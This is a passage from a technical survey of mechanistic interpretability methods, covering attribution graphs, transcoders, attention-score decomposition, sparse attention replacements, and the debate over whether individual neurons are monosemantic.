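B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

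Suppose a logit gets 3 from feature P and −1 from feature Q. The rescaled edges are 0.75 and 0.25. If P gets equal amounts from a token and an error term, each has an influence of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 on the logit. If Q's input comes entirely from another token, that token has an influence of 0.25. Together the two tokens account for 0.625 of the influence on the output, which Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement score. The other 0.375 comes from the error term, which nobody can interpret.

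By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and lowers the share of the behaviour explained, called the graph's completeness score, by 20%. The score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from tokens and features still in the graph. A higher score is better, unlike with the circuit completeness defined earlier. The table shows the trade-off between graph size and completeness for one acronym prompt.

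| Influence kept | Completeness score | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

Using absolute values lets features that work against the answer survive pruning, which some older search methods didn't ensure. It can also make a feature with no net effect look important, for example if the feature adds 5 to a logit by one route and subtracts 5 by another.

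### The acronym prompt

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with the single token "DAG". The attribution graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its initial in the right position, such as D in first position. These then activate features that promote "DA" followed by another letter, or all of "DAG". Other features detect that the text is partway through an acronym that already has an N.

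Each box in this account is a group of features that researchers put together by hand. For example, three features are active on "Digital", each for different spellings and contexts of the word. They form one group because only the word's first letter matters here, and all three have positive edges to the same later features. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it affects the attention patterns, which are held fixed in the graph.

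To test the graph, the researchers inhibited each group of features in the original model by setting them to the negative of their original values. Inhibiting the features for a word reduced the activation of the features for its initial. The group that promotes "DA" weakened when they inhibited either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicts. Inhibiting the group for a middle A barely changed the logit of "DAG" until they increased the strength to −5 times the original value. That group contains one feature, while the group for an initial D contains six.

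### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph contains evidence that the model uses both a memorised link from Dallas to Austin and a longer route that first identifies the state as Texas. In the longer route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the name of some capital, and the two sets of activated features together promote "Austin".

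When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features and those that promote "Austin" weakened, but the ones that promote capitals in general hardly changed. The model then named other states' capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the features that promote capitals but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the features that promote capitals were themselves inhibited, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

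In the most informative test, the researchers inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated features for California, taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". Some swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, but they needed stronger activations.

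Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line that contains it. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the likely last word only when done at the line break. They found features for the planned word in about half of the poems they examined.

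These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then explained only a small fraction of what the model does. The method failed, for example, on an obfuscated request to write malware, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

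A graph also leaves out inactive features, which sometimes matter most. Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. An explanation of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan has to include what kept the "can't answer" features off. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about known people with prompts about invented ones, such as "Michael Batkin".

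### Does the replacement work like the original?

The interventions are not fully independent of the graph. CLT features write to many layers, and adding a feature's vectors at each layer as the model runs could count its effect twice, because the change at layer 2 may already alter layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compute the changed MLP outputs in advance, hold them fixed up to a chosen layer, and let the model run normally after it. They also freeze the attention patterns in their tests. The direct effect of one feature on another is then almost certain to match the graph, because both come from the same decoder and encoder vectors. If A activates B and B activates C, changing A changes B almost automatically, so the more informative result is whether C changes.

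For each group, the researchers also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and they often had to push features well below zero to change the answer. Their results are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. Changes in the model's final output, such as a switch to "Sacramento", don't have this weakness, and Lindsey and colleagues regard them as the most important evidence.

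Two broader tests measured how well the graphs predict the original model's behavior. In the first, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how much each later feature changed. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Some of that agreement is automatic, for the reason just given.

The second test made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model, then compared how their activations changed. Ameisen and colleagues call agreement between these responses mechanistic faithfulness. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew substantially over further layers. Errors in the size of the responses grew faster than errors in their direction, perhaps because the replacement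 model keeps its normalisation divisors fixed. Larger CLTs did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstruct the model's activations better.

An attribution graph is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about neighbouring steps, but each link in a long chain needs to be tested in the original model.

### Weights that hold for every prompt

Each graph describes one prompt, but the CLT's weights are the same for all of them. For two features at the same position, the prompt-independent part of the edge is the virtual weight

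V = (sum of the source's decoder vectors up to the target's layer) · (the target's encoder vector)

These weights could in principle give a general circuit without any prompt, but interference makes most of them hard to read because it creates weights even between features that are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. Over about 150 million tokens, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together.

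They reduced the interference by multiplying each weight by the average strength of the source, counting tokens in proportion to the strength of the target:

corrected weight = V × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

Suppose one source has a virtual weight of 5 but is never active with the target, and another has a weight of 0.5 and an average strength of 4 when the target is active. Their corrected weights are 0 and 2. For the game feature, the correction removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee. But a source that always prevents the target from activating also gets a corrected weight of 0, because the two are never active together. The correction also leaves out everything that passes through attention heads.

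### Addition as a partial success

Another way to reduce interference is to study a small domain. For two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues could run all 10,000 sums and record which ones activate each feature. They kept the features active on at least ten sums, and most of the virtual weights between those features made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 get input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8.

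The graph for "36+59=" has parallel pathways. Some estimate the size of the sum, and another computes its last digit. In the last-digit pathway, a feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The estimated size and the last digit together determine the answer, 95. Inhibiting the "ends in 6" features weakened the last-digit pathway but left the size pathways mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Inhibiting "ends in 9" gave 91.

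The 6-and-9 features work like entries in a lookup table, and a short argument explains why the circuit needs such a step. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers separately computes f(x) + g(y) for some functions f and g. Now

f(1) + g(4) + f(2) + g(3) = f(1) + g(3) + f(2) + g(4)

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side exceeds twice the threshold. The right side must then exceed it too, so the feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A general "sum is 5" feature therefore can't depend directly on the two numbers and needs intermediate features for particular combinations.

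Even here, interpretation was difficult. The researchers had mistaken a 6-and-9 feature for one that responds to sums ending in 5 when they looked only at text examples. They noticed the mistake only because they could list every input, which nobody can do for a feature related to refusals or fictional characters. Grouping features is also harder in ordinary language. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve.

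### Open tools and larger studies

In 2025, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues released circuit-tracer, an open library that computes and prunes attribution graphs and runs interventions. Training the transcoders still takes the most compute, because each CLT feature has, on average, about half as many decoder vectors as the model has layers. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe an open library for this step in *CLT-Forge*. They trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. They report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 on this model and GPT-2.

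In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used circuit-tracer and per-layer transcoders to compare five Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They called a mechanism planning only if a feature for a future word caused the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. One test was "Someone who handles financial records is", where the article has to be "an" if the word after it is "accountant".

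The 14-billion-parameter model gave "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always gave "a". In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed features that promote "an". Ablating such planning features reduced the probability of "an". Multiplying them by five greatly improved performance on examples the models had got wrong, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, but multiplying random features did not. The effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all other features, so much of the influence passes through intermediate features.

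Their results for rhyming couplets were less like those from Claude. In the larger Qwen models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the second line written under this intervention led to the new rhyme no more often than the original line did. So the models could aim for a rhyme but showed little sign of writing the rest of the line to suit it. The study can't show whether larger open models would do so, because few have transcoders.

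Grouping and labelling the features takes most of a researcher's time. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) automated both steps, using MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the nodes. It records which input tokens account for each neuron's activation and which output logits the neuron changes. It then groups neurons with similar records and uses language models to write and score a description of each group.

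On the Dallas prompt, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating a group the system had labelled as promoting capital cities made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Ablating the group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating most other groups individually had little effect. For groups that people had formed by hand, machine-written descriptions predicted the neurons' input records about as well as an expert's descriptions (0.774 compared with 0.779) and their output records better (0.812 compared with 0.648). The machine's scores are for the best of 20 attempts, which gives it an advantage. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

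The same system found groups of neurons that influence a harmful answer. The test prompt comes from an impatient user with leftover pills, and the model gave dangerous advice 28% of the time. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, so those neurons normally help prevent the advice. Switching them off also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%.

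Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, extended attribution graphs to images. They trained a transcoder for each of the 34 MLP layers in the language part of Gemma-3-4B, which receives an image as 256 tokens. Image tokens can't be read like words, so the researchers used the image encoder's attention maps to see which region each token draws on, and experts labelled the features by hand. They report that features combining visual appearance with meaning appear only in the higher layers. However, they intervened on the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers and judged the outputs by eye. The experiments therefore show that the features control this replacement model, but the same test still has to be run on the original.

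## Explaining where attention heads look

Freezing the attention patterns makes an attribution graph linear, but the graph then shows what information moved between tokens without explaining why. Hanna and Ameisen note that the direct effects in such a graph are exact but leave out any effect a feature has on the attention patterns.

In some tasks, the missing part is most of the computation. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". This is induction, in which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. The frozen graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first mention to the logit for "Sally", but that edge doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" and not to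 "visiting".

The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. The graph has an edge from the letter B in the list of options to the answer "B", but it doesn't show why the model attends to that option. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues point out in *Progress on Attention* that all the interesting logic is in how the model selects this option.

### The score as a sum over pairs of features

A head's score for position i attending to position j is x_i · W_QK x_j, where x_i and x_j are the normalised stream vectors. Suppose we have learned features for the stream, so that each vector is a sum of feature directions v, scaled by their strengths f, plus a remainder made up of a constant and an error term. Multiplying out the two sums gives

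score(i, j) = Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) f_b(j) (v_a · W_QK v_b) + terms with a remainder

Each term in the double sum pairs a feature at the query position (where the head writes) with a feature at the key position (where it reads). The weight in brackets is exactly the same for every prompt if the normalisation divisors are fixed. In models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions, the weight also depends on how far apart the tokens are.

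Suppose features A and B are active at the query position with strengths 2 and 1, and feature C is active at the key position with strength 3. The weight is 0.5 for A with C and −1 for B with C.

| Change | A–C term | B–C term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 1 × 3 × (−1) = −3 | 0 |
| Remove B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Remove C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Double A and B | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| Double A, B and C | 12 | −12 | 0 |

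Doubling the features on one side doubles each term, and doubling them on both sides quadruples it. The score is therefore bilinear, meaning linear in each side when the other is held fixed. C is part of both terms, but removing it doesn't change the score, so a researcher who looked only at each feature's total would miss C.

The softmax that turns scores into attention weights is nonlinear. If the only other position has a score of 1, removing B raises the attention on C's position from 27% to 88%. If the other position has a score of 6, the same change raises it from 0.2% to 5%. A query feature that adds 10 to every position's score does not change the attention weights, even though it would be at the top of any list of large terms. Decomposing the difference between two positions' scores is safer. This difference is still a sum over pairs, and it equals the log of the ratio of the two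 positions' attention weights.

The number of terms is another difficulty. If 100 features are active at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions, and a 50-token prompt has 1,275 pairs of positions. Researchers therefore need a way to choose which heads and positions to examine.

### Following a score back through the model

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, trained SAEs on the embeddings and attention outputs of GPT-2 small and used transcoders for its MLP layers. With the attention patterns fixed, each feature's input is a weighted sum of earlier features. They traced an output back through those features, picked out the attention that mattered most, and split its score into contributions from pairs of features. They then traced the features in those pairs back in the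 same way, and repeated the process if one head's attention depended on another's.

Ge and colleagues prune the graph during the backward pass, whereas ordinary attribution finishes the pass before removing anything. Suppose a feature adds 0.1 to the output directly and 0.4 through a second feature that falls below the pruning threshold. Ordinary attribution gives the first feature a score of 0.5. Ge and colleagues stop the gradient when they reach the second feature, so the first feature scores 0.1. On 20 indirect-object prompts, their method recovered more of the output than ordinary attribution did at the same graph size.

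The output of a pruned graph equals the sum of its starting nodes' scores, so Ge and colleagues could measure how much a circuit explains without ablating anything, and self-repair can't distort the result. But the measurement applies to a graph with fixed attention, and it doesn't test what the original model would do if someone changed the circuit's features.

In one of their circuits, a feature in the layer 1 attention output is active inside square brackets, in text such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". An opening-bracket feature from the first MLP layer raises its activation and a closing-bracket feature lowers it. Both act mostly through head 1.1. At "3", which comes after one closing bracket, the opening-bracket feature contributes 314% of the final activation, so other inputs must cancel about two thirds of that contribution. Head 1.1 attends to brackets whatever the current token is, because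 the largest terms in the pairwise sum pair the bracket features with a constant in the head rather than with a feature of the current token.

In their induction example, "WebM" appears twice in a sentence. At the second "Web", a feature that predicts single capital letters gets 35% of its activation from one "M" feature at the first "M", and another 33% from seven related features. Most of this passes through head 5.1. The largest terms in the head's attention score pair a "Web" feature at the query with a "preceded by Web" feature at the key. Head 2.2, one of the previous-token heads in the indirect-object circuit, writes the "preceded by Web" feature.

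These are close readings of a few sentences, so they don't establish how often the same pairs control the head. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses a similar sum to look for more general statements. It treats each term as a rule that one feature at a token and another at a later token together make an output feature more or less likely.

### Which head carried the information

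A frozen graph also adds up the contributions of all heads, which hides the path the information took. Separating the paths is hard when two features are many layers apart. With 12 heads per layer, a path can go through any one head or skip the layer, so across ten layers there are 13¹⁰, or about 138 billion, possible paths.

Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Several heads in a layer can still contribute to the same edge, but no edge runs through a chain of heads in different layers. The contribution of a head to the edge from feature s to feature t, which they call its head loading, is

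a_s a_t (v_t · W_OV v_s) A(t, s)

where a_s and a_t are the features' activations and A(t, s) is the attention from t's position to s's. The researcher finds the heads with the largest loadings on an important edge, then splits those heads' scores into feature pairs.

Kamath and colleagues also tried keeping transcoders and adding learned features for the attention layers, but reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. Using SAEs on the residual stream reduces those errors, but edges through MLP layers are no longer linear. These edges may hold only for the prompt at hand, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve.

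### Induction, opposites and multiple choice

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads combine a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the calculation of where certain heads attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads normally compensate.

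A head's attention score can contain several independent matches. In a version of the example with "Aunt Mary Sue", the second "Mary" matches a feature for tokens that follow "Mary", and "name of aunt or uncle" features at the two positions match each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", are weak. A single pair of query and key directions therefore can't describe what the head attends to.

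Haiku completes the French prompt 'Le contraire de "petit" est "' ('The opposite of "small" is "') with "grand". The earlier graph had an edge from features for small to features for large, but did not explain the reversal. A small group of heads carries this edge, and features for "opposite" at the query position help determine where these heads attend. When Kamath and colleagues inhibited the "opposite" features, the model began to predict "petit" and synonyms such as "faible". Inhibiting features for adjectives at the key position had a similar but weaker effect.

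The multiple-choice prompt asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The heads that carry "B" to the answer tend to attend to any token with an active "correct answer" feature, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to A or C, and they report that the results support the mechanism. But they couldn't fully explain how the model identifies 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

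### Heads that check an answer

In one case, the identity of the head matters more than the features it carries. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features that lead to the answer get their input from similar features on "banana", but Kamath and colleagues found that different heads carry this input in the two cases. Concordance heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and discordance heads do so when it doesn't. The yellow–banana pair raises the score of the concordance heads and lowers that of the discordance heads, while the red–banana pair does the reverse.

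Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to check sums. For "18+5=23?", a feature for numbers five apart matches the "5". The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the one given.

The names describe what the heads do on these prompts, but heads can behave quite differently on other text. Researchers can test such labels with HeadVis, a tool Anthropic has since released and described on its Transformer Circuits Thread. It displays a head's attention and feature attributions across a broad range of text.

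### Splitting heads into smaller units

All of these methods keep the model's own heads, but one head may do several jobs, and several heads may share a job. Such overlap is called attention superposition, by analogy with superposition of features. Jermyn and colleagues found evidence for it in an 18-layer model. They trained features that move between tokens using a learned mix of the existing heads' attention patterns. Restricting each feature to a single head usually required two to four times as many active features to reach the same error.

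He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced each attention layer with a much wider one, called low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). Each Lorsa head reads one direction w and writes one direction o. Its activation at position i is

z(i) = Σ_j A(i, j) (w · x_j)

and the layer's output is the sum of z(i) o over the K heads with the largest activations. If a head gives 90% of its attention to a token where w · x is 2 and 10% to one where it is −1, its activation is 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7. Training minimises the squared difference between this output and the original layer's.

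| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of QK weights | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Lorsa recovered narrower versions of known heads, including one in Pythia-160M that performs induction only for the word "you". Two of the model's original heads contribute almost equally to it, and about a quarter of the learned heads are spread over several original ones. For "36+62=" in Llama, three Lorsa heads bring the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4 to 6, and one to numbers ending in 6 to 8, so only 36 fits all three. In the version published in 2026, He and colleagues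 also describe heads that perform induction on characters instead of whole tokens.

In automated tests on Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads were easier to interpret than SAE features in 6 of 24 comparisons, harder in 3, and no different in 15. However, most Lorsa heads are never active, which wastes much of the extra computation. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to random starting weights, which are not aligned with the small subspace that attention outputs occupy. Starting the heads inside that subspace sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and improved reconstruction. Lorsa's errors also correlate with those of SAEs trained on the same layer, so both methods may fail to capture the same structure.

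Lorsa simplifies what a head moves much more than where it attends. Reconstruction got significantly worse when He and colleagues gave the QK part fewer dimensions, so they kept it at full size and shared it across groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads. Jermyn and colleagues had a similar difficulty with QK diagonalisation, which learns matched query and key features so that the score is a sum over matches instead of all pairs. With one direction per feature, they couldn't get the normalised squared error of the attention patterns down to about 0.25 without using too many active features. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more didn't help. They suspect that a reasonable number of one-dimensional matches can't describe how a head's attention is directed to a position.

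### Replacing attention and MLP layers together

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which developed Lorsa, has combined it with transcoders to replace both the attention and MLP layers with learned parts. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced a public tool that draws graphs from these replacement models for Qwen3-1.7B. Lorsa heads are nodes in the graph, and selecting one shows the single features and feature pairs that contribute most to its attention score. Neither the announcement nor Neuronpedia's release page, *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, gives reconstruction errors or typical graph sizes, so it is unclear whether the errors that led Kamath and colleagues to give up transcoders are smaller here.

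Retraining the model is another way to shrink the graph. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections have no effect, then fitted cross-layer transcoders to the sparse and original versions. Both sets of transcoders had replacement scores above 80%. On average, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. In one example it needed five heads, while the original needed more than 40. But these graphs explain the retrained model, and the original may reach the same answer in another way.

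Much of the open software still can't explain attention patterns. The library that Draye and colleagues released in 2026 freezes these patterns when it computes attribution graphs, and its developers list attention attribution as future work.

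## Choosing the unit: neurons, learned features or retrained models

The circuits so far have used whole heads, neurons, SAE features, transcoder features and Lorsa heads as nodes. The choice of unit affects how much extra training it requires, how many nodes the circuit needs, how easily a person can interpret each node, and how closely the circuit follows the original model's computation. No unit is best on all four. For example, cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train, while the model's own neurons need no extra training.

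### The case for learned features

The main argument for SAEs and transcoders has been that neurons look unreadable. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and the superposition hypothesis predicts that many neurons will be. A learned dictionary (the set of features an SAE or transcoder finds) is meant to separate the features that share a neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that many learned features are much less mixed than individual neurons and that some of them affect the model's behaviour. It also says that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

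Learned features are also useful outside the MLP layers. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so researchers need a way to find directions to interpret, and an SAE can find them without labeled data.

### What dictionaries miss, split and absorb

The error term is the most visible fault. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that it has structure, so it matters more than random noise would. A linear function of the activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. A larger SAE therefore won't necessarily reduce the error on the prompt a researcher is studying, and a trace still stops wherever an error node supplies most of the input.

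Feature splitting makes the size of a circuit depend on the size of the dictionary. A single feature for cities in a small dictionary might be split into separate features for European and American cities in a larger one. With enough splitting, one strong influence becomes ten weak ones, and a pruning threshold may remove them all.

Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues (2024) found it in features for a word's first letter. A feature for words that start with S can fail to activate on "short" because a feature for "short" also represents the first letter. The sparsity penalty favors this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "means short" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation on "short" is their sum. With one feature for each direction, reconstructing the activation takes a total strength of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them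 reconstructs it equally well with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The SAE therefore reduces its penalty by using the single feature and leaving the "starts with S" feature off for "short". Ablating the "starts with S" feature would then leave the model's spelling of "short" intact, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model spells this word by a different mechanism.

Dictionaries also differ between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features each on the same Llama 3 8B activations, using different random starting weights, and only about 30% of the features were shared. Two researchers could therefore correctly trace the same behaviour in the same model and still get different nodes.

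The usual scores don't reliably detect these problems. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, yet an SAE can do about as well on it as on a trained one, both at reconstructing activations and in automated interpretability tests. This may be because the text itself has sparse, overlapping features that a random network largely preserves. Some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but a score averaged over all features can't show which. The remedy is to run the same analysis on a random network and compare the results, as Li and colleagues did for their Othello probes.

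### Neurons before the down-projection

Arora and colleagues argue that neurons looked like poor units partly because researchers measured them in the wrong place. Earlier comparisons with SAEs treated the entries of an MLP layer's output as the neurons. The neurons' activations come one step earlier, before the layer multiplies them by its output matrix (the down-projection).

MLP activations have a privileged basis, unlike MLP outputs. For example, if one neuron controls the verb form in Llama 3.1 8B, the vector it writes will usually have a nonzero number in each of the output's 4,096 entries, so a circuit made of output entries may need hundreds of nodes to represent that neuron's contribution.

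Arora and colleagues tested this on the four agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues had used. They found each circuit with 300 pairs of prompts and tested it on 40 others. When they ranked nodes with integrated gradients, circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries with similar scores, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Relevance patching closed that gap and needed only one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons were enough for a faithfulness near 1 and a completeness near 0. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, and each one counts as a separate node at every token.

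Neurons kept their lead in circuits found from the original sentences alone, without partner prompts. This makes the method more widely useful, since most behaviours in ordinary text have no natural partner prompt.

The comparison favored SAEs in one way, because it again counted a whole error term as a single node, and neuron circuits have no error terms. But the main experiment used only one family of SAEs, and subject-verb agreement is a simple task. The neuron circuits also leave out the attention heads, which run normally while neurons outside the circuit are held at their averages. Even a circuit with a perfect score therefore wouldn't show how the subject's number gets to the position before the verb.

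A neuron circuit has far more edges than neurons. The 1,000 strongest neurons can have up to about 500,000 edges between them on one prompt, and Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 edges to get a faithfulness above 0.8. To get this result, they had to block the gradient through the MLP layers in between, so that each edge measured only a direct effect. A diagram of that many edges is unreadable, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit also has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their later system, ADAG, groups the neurons automatically.

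### Cities, states and capitals

Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions like the one about Dallas and traced them in the chat version of the model. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups (capital, state, Dallas, Texas, say a capital, say Austin). These groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder, even though the two studies used different models and different kinds of nodes.

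The groups were tested by multiplying their activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Rescaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of the 50 questions, rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

Some neurons fit their group labels only loosely. The description of one "Dallas" neuron is mainly about Houston, and that of one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un". The researchers selected the 23 neurons by their descriptions and chose a factor for each group, so the case study is good evidence that some neurons play these roles but little evidence about the other 234.

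### Does each neuron have one job?

A small circuit of neurons is most useful if each neuron does one thing. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, claims that most neurons do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), an essay he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers misread the best-known evidence for superposition.

In a gated MLP layer, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and a negative activation writes the reverse of the neuron's vector. These two directions, or poles, can have different meanings, so Cammarata counts them separately. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

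He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one pattern starts detecting related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final list looks arbitrary if you haven't seen the middle step. In another case, quoted by the newsletter thezvi, a neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to what looked like random strings in web addresses. The strings turned out to be encoded words containing "pr".

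Superposition predicts that the features sharing a neuron are unrelated, so knowing one tells you almost nothing about the others, whereas recursive generalization predicts that they are closely related. Cammarata trained versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds, but he reports that these neurons didn't combine unrelated things. When he changed the architecture but kept the original size and training data, the share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%.

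Cammarata has also changed his mind about the car-and-dog circuit he found with Chris Olah in 2019, which gave superposition its name. He now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from the dog neurons, and he knows of no second published circuit of the same form.

Other evidence suggests packing is at least possible. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) took an MLP layer with 8,192 sparsely active neurons from a language model and trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate it. The small layer's normalised error was 0.078, so an eighth of the neurons could nearly reproduce the larger layer's output. But the small layer was trained only to copy the larger one, and a network trained on text from the start may not pack its neurons this way.

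Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, the residual stream would still be in superposition, because far more neurons write to it than it has dimensions. A circuit could therefore have perfectly readable nodes and still have interference in the edges between them.

### Why 90% is not an improvement on 1.7%

In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. thezvi points out that this figure is not directly comparable to the new 90%.

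In the 2023 project, one language model wrote an explanation of each neuron, and a model then predicted the neuron's activations from that explanation. A neuron counted only if the predictions were accurate enough. It could fail because it had no simple meaning, or because the explanation or the predictions were poor. The 2026 audit tests whether a pole has one main job, which is an easier standard to meet than an accurate prediction of its activations. The two studies also differ in the model, the tools and the unit counted.

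According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with current AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, and these are the same neurons as in 2023, so most of the apparent rise since then must come from the tools and the standard for what counts as one main meaning.

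### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

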